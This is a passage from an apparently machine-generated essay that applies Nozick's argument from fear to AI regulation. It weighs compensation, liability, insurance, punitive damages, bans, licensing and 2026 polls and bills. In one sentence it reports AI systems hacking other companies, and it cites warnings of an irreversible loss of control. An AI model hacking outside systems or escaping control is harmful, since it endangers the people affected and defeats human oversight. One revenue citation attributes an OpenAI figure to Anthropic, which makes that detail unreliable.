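An earlier report by Mills (2026) in *Scoop* gave a higher figure, citing unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion in late September, which would be just over $8.50 each. Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). A full year at that rate would be $68 billion, or a little over $8 each. The comparison is rough because the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently.

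A company could not hand over all its revenue anyway, because it has to pay for staff and computers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) cites a report that OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter.

Even a small risk of extinction would cost more than this. At $10 million per death, a one-in-a-million risk comes to $10 per person, or $82 billion in total. At Amodei's 25%, the payment would be $2.5 million per person, assuming for the sake of the calculation that "really, really badly" means everyone dies.

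AI companies might be able to afford to compensate people for fear alone. Suppose a billion people are afraid of AI, and a day of fear is worth $2, the price used earlier to illustrate Adler's proposal. If each of them is afraid on one day a year, their fear costs $2 billion, or 4% of OpenAI's reported annualized revenue. If each is afraid on 100 days, it costs $200 billion, four times that revenue. Surveys have not measured how often people are afraid of AI, so nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. Nozick's remark that almost nobody could afford to pay for general fear may therefore not be true of AI companies if the fear is mild, but it is almost certainly true if many people live as his acquaintance does.

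A company would also have trouble identifying the people who are afraid. If it paid only those who said they were frightened, everyone would have a reason to say so. Paying $50 to everyone alive would avoid this but cost $410 billion. Negotiating in advance, as Nozick's market compensation requires, would be even harder, because some people would not accept a chance of human extinction at any price.

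### Who causes the fear

In Nozick's town, a general permission causes the fear, so no single attacker could remove it by staying at home. AI companies make a similar argument about themselves. Downes quotes Anthropic's argument that one company pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" but would not create the wider deliberation that is missing. Anthropic also told investors that a serious incident involving any company's advanced AI could turn the public against the whole industry, even if Anthropic's own models had caused no harm.

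However, there are far fewer leading AI developers than potential attackers in a town. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto says he thinks two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, dominate the most advanced work. If two well-known men committed all the assaults in a town, it would be odd to say that nobody in particular caused the fear. The claim that there is nobody to charge is therefore weaker for AI, although deciding how much each company should pay would be hard.

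Competition between developers creates a further difficulty, because full compensation depends on a baseline, the position people would have been in without the act. Suppose two companies can each release a system with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and if one holds back, the other will go ahead. Whichever company releases its system can argue that it owes people nothing, because they would have faced the same 5% risk anyway. Nozick leaves the choice of baseline open, and in this case that choice determines whether the company owes compensation.

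The better baseline is a world in which neither company releases the system. Otherwise two robbers waiting for the same victim could each use the other as an excuse. A developer would have a better excuse if it made everyone safer than they would otherwise have been, for instance by releasing a system with a 3% risk before a careless rival released one with 5%, though it would still be exposing people to the 3% risk.

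Critics of AI may also contribute to the fear. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI developers themselves believed the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that anxiety about AI reached "new highs" that week, although it is unclear how anyone measured this. On a programme broadcast by TPT, the journalist Amrith Ramkumar attributed the reaction to the severity of Coxon's claims, his departure, and earlier incidents in which AI systems had hacked other companies.

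Public fear prompted by a warning is still linked to AI development unless the warning is false or greatly exaggerated. Similarly, a neighbour who tells the acquaintance about the stranger's plan is not to blame for his fear unless the neighbour invented the story.

Nobody can yet show which kind of warning Coxon's was, but other people who know the field have given similar ones. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. In 2023 a group of AI experts and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their agreement is some evidence that the danger is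 real, but experts have shared mistaken fears before.

According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people took the statement by Anthropic's Evan Hubinger that AI could kill all humans as either a blunder or "fear marketing" ahead of the company's share sale. Axios disagrees, pointing out that influential figures have held the same view for years. Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, for example, has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%.

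Even if the statement had been marketing, that would not excuse the company, because it would have frightened people for profit while continuing to build what they feared. But Anthropic's chief executive also wants the industry to slow down, so a rule that discounts fear spread by people who want restrictions might apply to his company's warnings. The rule should not discount fear spread by developers. Otherwise, a company could weaken the case for restricting it by calling for restrictions and frightening the public itself.

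### Whether a ban would make people feel safer

A prohibition is less likely to reassure people about AI than about assault. A town's law against assault does a lot to reassure its residents even if the next country has no such law, because someone there would have to travel to break their arms. A catastrophic AI system could come from anywhere, so an American who fears extinction has reason to fear foreign developers even if her own country has no developers.

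Suppose she would pay $50 a year to be rid of her fear of AI: $30 for her fear of American companies and $20 for her fear of developers elsewhere. The United States then bans advanced AI. The $30 fear disappears, but her fear of foreign developers rises to $35, because she thinks they will now take the lead and will be less careful. The ban has removed only $15 worth of fear. If she also starts to worry about attack by a country with better AI, and would pay $20 to be rid of that worry, the ban has left her $5 worse off.

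A worldwide ban would avoid much of this, but the US and Chinese governments, the two that matter most, did not seem ready for one in September 2026. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

People might also fear secret projects. If a ban led developers to work in secret, a year without news could mean either that nobody was building dangerous systems or that somebody was hiding them. Bribing assault victims to keep quiet has the same drawback, since people can't tell whether a lack of reports means a lack of assaults.

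The cost of advanced AI makes complete secrecy less likely. NDTV's *IPO-Bound Anthropic Warns Of 'Existential Risks To Humanity'* reports that Anthropic has committed more than $800 billion to computing power, under agreements that run as far as 2045. Data centres on that scale would be hard to hide. But a government might conceal a smaller project, and people might fear one whether or not it existed.

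Inspection could calm some people more than a ban would. Amodei proposes that AI companies give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to their systems to investigate incidents and check whether the companies do what they claim. This would help people who are afraid because they do not know what developers are doing, but it would do little for people who think developers should not be building such systems. A critical inspection report could also frighten both groups.

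A survey could provide some evidence on whether a ban would reduce fear. Researchers could tell some respondents to imagine an American ban, others a worldwide ban with inspections, and the rest no ban, then ask each group how afraid they would be. People may not predict their own feelings well, but their answers would still be better evidence than polls on whether they support a slowdown.

### Fears that a ban would cause

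If the effects of permitting an act count, as Nozick holds, then the effects of prohibiting it also count, including any fear the prohibition causes.

One such fear is of falling behind a hostile state. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) notes that any move to slow American companies risks giving China an advantage. Amodei shares this concern even though he wants development to slow down. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Kill Humans?* (2026) quotes him saying that if development goes too slowly, "the wrong people will be in charge of the technology".

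Nozick counts general fear without asking who is to blame for it. The fear that a hostile state would use AI to attack therefore still counts, even though supporters of a ban might rightly answer that the state would be to blame. But he can hold this fear to the same standard of evidence. A company that profits from building AI has a motive to exaggerate how far ahead its foreign rivals would get, just as a campaigner for a ban has a motive to exaggerate the danger of extinction.

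Other people fear losing the benefits of AI. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. He also writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. A patient who believes this may be terrified of a ban.

The patient's fear of dying without a cure can be a reason not to ban AI, even though it could never be a reason to force a company to build it. Like the grocer's dread of the supermarket, her fear isn't of a boundary crossing, since cancer violates nobody's rights. But Nozick requires a boundary crossing because he is asking when people may prohibit something. The patient is objecting to a prohibition, not asking anyone to penalise a developer, and a prohibition's bad effects can count against it even if they violate nobody's rights.

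How much these fears matter depends on the restriction. A permanent ban would deny the patient any cure that only AI could find. A slowdown of a year or two, which is closer to what Amodei wants, would delay a cure, which could be fatal for some patients but not for most. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would combine the slowdown with limits on the sale of advanced chips to China, so that China does not overtake the United States during it. This might reassure Americans who fear China, but restrictions meant to keep China behind could easily worsen the fears of Chinese citizens.

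### A verdict on each premise

The argument's premises fare differently for extinction and for a large cyberattack that people would survive:

| Premise | Extinction | Large cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| People would fear the harm even if sure of full compensation | Fails, because nobody could be compensated | Unknown; likely for pain or exposure, unlikely for lost money |
| Permitting AI development spreads this fear among everyone at risk | Holds for some people; how many live in fear is unknown | Unknown |
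| The fear comes from a general permission, not from one developer | Holds in part, since a few known companies are responsible for much of the danger | Holds in part, for the same reason |
| People who never suffer the harm receive nothing for their fear | Holds, though companies might be able to pay for mild fear | Holds, with the same qualification |
| A ban would leave people less afraid | Unknown; doubtful if only one country adopts it | Unknown |

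The failure of the first premise does not make it permissible to risk human extinction. Someone who wants to prohibit AI development because it might kill everyone has a better argument than the one from fear, namely that nobody could ever compensate for the harm. That person must still show that the risk is large enough to justify a prohibition, and the public's fear is poor evidence of its size.

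For cyberattacks and other harms that people would survive, the argument could justify a ban, rather than only compensation, if the ban made people feel safer. If people would be just as afraid with a ban, the argument gives no reason to adopt one, even if all its other premises are true.

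## Restrictions beyond what damages would justify

If fear is a reason to restrict AI, it should support restrictions beyond making developers pay actual damages, which compensate for harm that has already occurred. Actual damages leave out the fear of people who are never harmed. They also leave out losses too large for a company to pay, but lawyers have designed ways of dealing with those losses without appealing to fear. Only what these schemes don't cover can support the argument from fear.

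Suppose a company runs an AI system with a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion loss, so the expected damage is $1 billion a year. If the company had to bear all of it, it would run the system only if doing so were worth more than that, and it would pay for any safety measure that cost less than the damage it prevented. In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), Weil, a law professor, argues that liability has an advantage over detailed safety rules because the government need not know how to make an AI system safe. Developers have most of the expertise, and liability gives them a reason to work out how to make their systems safe.

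Liability works less well if the company cannot pay the full damages. If it has only $20 billion, a $100 billion loss costs it no more than a $20 billion loss would. Its expected bill is then $200 million a year, and its potential victims bear the other $800 million. Weil points out in Noema that once the damages would bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm could get.

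### Compulsory insurance

A legislature could require the company to buy insurance before running the system. An insurer can charge more for a dangerous system, inspect the company's precautions, or refuse to cover it. However, a company that knows its insurer will pay has less reason to be careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers make an industry safer only when their efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard.

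Trout thinks this could happen with advanced AI, but probably not without a law requiring insurance. He would limit the requirement to catastrophic risks and encourage developers to form a specialised insurer, ideally one they owned jointly. A developer could not meet the requirement by insuring itself through a subsidiary. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he may have an interest in the proposal, although he says the company did not fund the research.

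Insurance also has a limit, which Weil said in 2024 tended to be around $10 billion. With that much cover, the company in the example could pay $30 billion, which raises the expected payments to $300 million a year and leaves $700 million a year uncovered.

Nozick asks whether people may forbid someone to take a risk if he could not pay for the harm it might cause. He thinks a society that did so would hardly be free, because it would punish people who never harmed anyone. But he also asks why some people should bear the costs of other people's freedom. Whatever the answer, the reason for requiring insurance is that victims may go uncompensated, which would hold even if nobody were afraid.

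No ordinary insurance policy could pay out after human extinction. A proposal called apocalypse insurance would therefore make AI developers pay everyone in advance for the risk to their lives, and pay more if they behaved recklessly. The rationale is that gambling with other people's property without the means to repay them is a kind of theft, even if the gamble succeeds. The scheme is a version of Nozick's option of compensating everyone at risk, and it is just as hard to measure the risk and agree on a price. A developer might also offer people a share of the wealth its AI would create, but this would cost the developer nothing now and be worthless if everyone died.

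Whether apocalypse insurance would compensate people for fear depends on who sets the price. A regulator who multiplied the probability of death by a standard value for a life would leave fear out. If people named their own price, a frightened person would ask for more, so the payment would already cover her fear.

### Punitive damages

Weil would use punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation, to make developers pay for risks that no insurer could cover. If an AI system caused a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would make the developer pay for having risked the catastrophe as well as for the accident.

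Suppose the system in the example causes such an accident once every two years on average. To make the company bear the missing $700 million a year, the court would add $1.4 billion to its bill each time, since

½ × $1.4 billion = $700 million.

The company would then face the whole expected damage even though it could never pay for the catastrophe itself. In Nozick's sense, this extra charge is a penalty and so prohibits the act, but Weil uses it more like a price, since a company that thinks its system is worth the risk may still run the system.

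The scheme is much harder to apply to extinction. Weil gives the example of a system that might kill a million people, with odds of one in 10,000, or wipe out humanity, with odds of one in a million. At $10 million a life, roughly the figure American regulators use, the expected harm is

$1 billion + $82 billion = $83 billion.

If the chance of a smaller accident happening first were only one in ten, the court would have to add $830 billion to the damages for that accident, and the company would go bankrupt after all. The Institute for Law & AI acknowledges that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks if "warning shots", accidents that reveal a larger danger, are unlikely.

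Developers might also learn to prevent warning shots without making a catastrophe less likely. In the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil accepts that this could happen. He proposes charging developers most for accidents whose prevention would also reduce the larger danger, but a court would need to understand the technology well to identify them.

American law would have to change too. Courts currently award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far they can exceed compensation. According to Harvard College (2026), by February 2026 Weil's plan also included strict liability, which makes a company pay even if it was careful, and insurance requirements that increase with a system's dangerous capabilities.

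Even the full plan would miss some harms. The Institute for Law & AI thinks that if one developer's progress led its rivals to hurry and take less care, courts could not appropriately hold that developer liable for what the rivals did. The plan would also do nothing for people whose only harm was fear, since they would have no accident to sue over.

### What fear adds to the bill

Suppose 100 million people would each pay $50 a year to be free of their fear of the system. Their fear would then cost $5 billion a year, five times the expected damage. The total cost, including the expected damage, would be $6 billion a year.

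If the system is worth $3 billion a year to its owner and users, the company will keep running it even if it has to pay for the full $1 billion in expected damage. But if the true cost is $6 billion, people as a whole would be better off without it. In such a case, fear could justify a restriction that liability would not.

The total is probably too high, however, because it may count the same loss twice. Someone who says she would pay $50 to be free of her fear may really be thinking of what she would pay to escape the danger. If the $100 billion loss would fall equally on the 100 million people, her share is $1,000, and a 1% chance of losing it is worth $10. She may also offer something extra to avoid the chance of a large loss, as people do when they insure their homes. Only the rest is dread. Her $50 might break down like this:

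| Part of the $50 | Each person | 100 million people | Would certain compensation remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $10 | $1 billion | Yes |
| Extra to avoid the chance of a large loss | $15 | $1.5 billion | Yes |
| Dread | $25 | $2.5 billion | No |

If nobody will compensate her, the $50 already covers her expected loss, and the total cost is $5 billion. If compensation is certain, the company bears the $1 billion in expected damage and the public bears $2.5 billion in dread, for a total of $3.5 billion. The $6 billion figure is right only if all $50 is for the unpleasantness of being afraid, which Adler's fear-days measure. Researchers could isolate that part by telling respondents that a fund would repay every loss, then asking what they would pay to stop being afraid.

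Nozick makes a related complaint about the economist E. J. Mishan, whose method for calculating compensation for a risk of death added the financial and emotional losses of the people the victim would leave behind. Nozick objects that a person's own price for accepting the risk already reflects his concern for them. If a father asks for $1,000, including $200 because he worries about how his daughter would cope, adding another $200 for her grief would count it twice. Nozick makes an exception for people the victim has obligations to but doesn't care about.

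If Nozick is right, Mishan's mistake is to count the grief after a death twice. It doesn't follow that the father's price already includes the dread a neighbour feels beforehand for her own life, so her dread should count too, though nobody's should be counted more than once.

The standard value of a life can also include some compensation for fear. Economists often estimate this value from the extra wages that employers pay for dangerous jobs. If workers ask for more partly because they dread an accident, the $10 million that a court would use to set punitive damages already covers some of that dread. Adding a separate charge for fear would then count some of it twice, though nobody knows how much.

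Fear also counts in favor of a restriction only if the restriction would remove it, and a ban on AI might not remove much. Suppose compensation is certain, and banning the system would eliminate the $1 billion in expected damage but only half of the $2.5 billion in dread. The ban would save $2.25 billion a year, less than the $3 billion the system is worth. An independent test costing $200 million a year that removed a fifth of the dread, or $500 million, would be worthwhile even if it prevented no damage.

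### Which restrictions fear supports best

Fear most strongly supports restrictions that relieve a lot of well-founded fear, impose little burden, and would end if the fear lost its basis. A company could calm the public by proving that its system is safe, or by advertising, which leaves the danger unchanged. If fear were the only reason for a restriction, successful advertising would remove that reason just as proof of safety would. A restriction that should remain after such advertising needs another reason, usually expected harm.

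Public fear supports independent testing more strongly than it supports any other restriction. Testing costs far less than a ban, and good results give people a reason to be less afraid. Advertising might calm people and reduce the demand for tests, but they would still be exposed to any danger the tests could find. Proof that a system is safe would make further tests of it unnecessary, but obtaining that proof would require testing.

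Nozick's reply about secret assaults directly supports requiring disclosure, since people cannot estimate their risk if nobody tells them about the attacks. Even if advertising had calmed the public, people would still need accident reports to know whether their calm was justified. Disclosure is cheaper than testing, and a developer that could prove its system safe would have little danger to disclose. But a developer's list of everything that might go wrong could frighten people without helping them judge the danger.

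Licensing forbids developers to release an advanced AI system until a regulator approves it. This can penalise a developer whose system would never harm anyone, so licensing needs a stronger justification than a testing requirement does. Public fear can contribute to that justification if the regulator bases its decisions on evidence. If a regulator refused a licence to a system that had passed every reasonable test because people were nervous, it would be punishing the developer for unfounded fear. Nor should a developer earn a licence just by calming the public with advertising, because the expected harm would remain.

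Nozick may also require people who forbid a risky activity to compensate those they disadvantage. However, Handfield notes in *Nozick, prohibition, and no-fault motor insurance* that Nozick has no theory of what counts as a disadvantage. An AI company would probably receive no compensation, since Nozick denies that residents owe any to a manufacturer they stop from using an unusually dangerous process.

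A conditional ban stops careful developers along with careless ones. Fear supports it only if the danger is credible and testing and licensing would leave people much more afraid than the ban would. If the ban lasts until there is proof of safety, that proof would also remove the basis for the fear. If it lasts only until people feel comfortable, an advertising campaign could end it while the danger remained.

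Fear gives the least support to a permanent ban, because what people reasonably fear changes with the evidence. If the banned systems were proved safe, neither fear nor expected harm would justify the ban, but it would stay in force until the legislature repealed it. Supporters could reply that nobody will ever be able to prove these systems safe, or that people should not build a mind superior to their own even if it is safe. Neither reply depends on how frightened people are, since the first is a prediction about evidence and the second is a moral view about humanity's place.

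### What actual proposals appeal to

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing AI that would surpass people at nearly all mental tasks. According to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and prominent figures from both the left and the right.

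The condition about scientific consensus concerns expected harm, while the one about public buy-in concerns consent. The institute complains that companies are developing dangerous technology without that buy-in. If scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe but the public remained terrified, the ban would continue because only the first condition would be met. The argument from fear would not justify continuing it, since the fear would no longer match the evidence, but someone who thinks people are entitled to refuse even a safe technology could still support the ban.

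The appeal to consent sounds close to Nozick's theory, but Nozick requires the consent of each person whose boundary an act would cross, and a majority cannot give it for everyone else. If 70% of the public accepted superintelligence, the other 30% would face the same risk without having agreed to it. Requiring everyone's agreement would let one person block the technology permanently. The statement's demand for "strong public buy-in" is a political compromise between majority rule and unanimity, and it does not set a percentage.

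In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much stricter law in the US Congress. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules, and then require federal approval before deployment. The bill therefore combines a permanent ban, a conditional ban and licensing. The Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* adds that individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty".

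The sponsors appeal to expected harm. Sanders calls AI an existential threat, and Casar says superintelligence could kill "countless numbers of people". Their bill counts an AI as superintelligent if it is able to destroy or disempower humanity, even if it is unlikely to do so. The permanent ban would therefore apply even if developers had proved that a system capable of catastrophe would never cause one. This fits a belief that such proof is impossible better than it fits an argument from fear.

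Milder measures are also based on harm. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. President Trump and technology executives later agreed on voluntary measures that included independent evaluation of AI models, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Companies that refuse evaluation therefore face no penalty.

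None of these measures has public distress as its main stated justification, perhaps because supporters consider the danger a better reason or expect opponents to dismiss fear as irrational. Either way, Nozick's argument would add to their case.

### Polls on bans and slowdowns

Americans' support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative pollsters offer. When Data for Progress described the Sanders and Casar proposal to more than 1,300 likely voters in September 2026, 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 63% of Republicans and 72% of Democrats supported it. But the question combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban on superintelligence, so the result does not show how many would support the ban alone.

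Quinnipiac's poll later that month gave people more choices. According to El Balad, 30% wanted to pause the development of powerful AI until its safety could be assessed and 47% wanted to slow it down for the same purpose. Another 14% favoured the current pace and 5% a faster one. CBS News similarly found that Americans would rather slow AI development than stop it. Many people who support a pause in one poll might therefore choose a milder option if offered one.

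An earlier poll, released with the Statement on Superintelligence, included a condition similar to the statement's. A participant in the discussion of plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe. Only 5% supported the status quo of fast, unregulated development. The poll came from an organisation campaigning for a ban, so its wording deserves a close look, but its result is not far from Quinnipiac's, in which 77% wanted a pause or a slowdown for the sake of safety.

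The restrictions that fear best supports are also the ones people most agree on. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% wanted AI companies to be required to meet independent safety standards, nearly three times as many as wanted a pause. But 69% also thought it important for the United States to keep competing with China on AI. Someone who holds both views can consistently support testing, but a ban in the United States alone would force her to choose between safety and competing with China.

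These answers are weak evidence about fear, because people can support safety standards for AI without being afraid of it. They can also want a slowdown for other reasons, such as job losses. The Los Angeles Times reports that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and that roughly eight in ten wanted the government to make protecting workers a priority, about as many as wanted it to keep AI under human control. Job losses do not count in Nozick's argument, so support for slowing AI down does not by itself show fear of a catastrophe.

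### The case against following alarm

Critics of these proposals say governments should not make policy in a state of alarm. Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that he would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", and Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes him saying it would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution. If he is even partly right about the benefits, an unnecessary ban would give up a lot, but the size of the benefits does not show that the danger is small.

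A better version of the criticism is that alarm is a poor guide to the size of a danger, as the shark scare of 2001 showed. In the worked example, if new evidence reduced the yearly chance of the $100 billion loss from 1% to 0.1%, the expected damage would fall to $100 million, but people might remain just as afraid. A restriction set according to their fear would then stay the same, even though the danger was a tenth as large.

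Sanders responds to critics that he would rather be called an alarmist than be "asleep at the wheel". This is reasonable if the danger is real, but the same reasoning would justify any precaution against any imaginable disaster unless he also considered how likely the disaster is and what drawbacks the precaution has. He points to scientists who share his view, so his case depends on their evidence.

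The critics' standard should also apply to confidence. Trout identifies overconfidence as a problem in the AI industry, which is young and has many optimistic founders. If legislators ignored a nervous public and listened only to the founders, they would still be letting emotion guide policy. Weil's punitive damages are attractive here because a court would ask what risk the developer should have recognised, and neither the developer's optimism nor the public's fear would settle that question.

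Alarm can still be a good reason to investigate. Congress had done little about AI by September 2026, and public concern may persuade it to hold hearings or pay for tests. But legislators should look for evidence of the danger before they impose drastic restrictions. If they must act before the evidence is clear, they can make a restriction expire on a fixed date unless they vote to renew it, so that its supporters have to justify it again once the public has had time to calm down.
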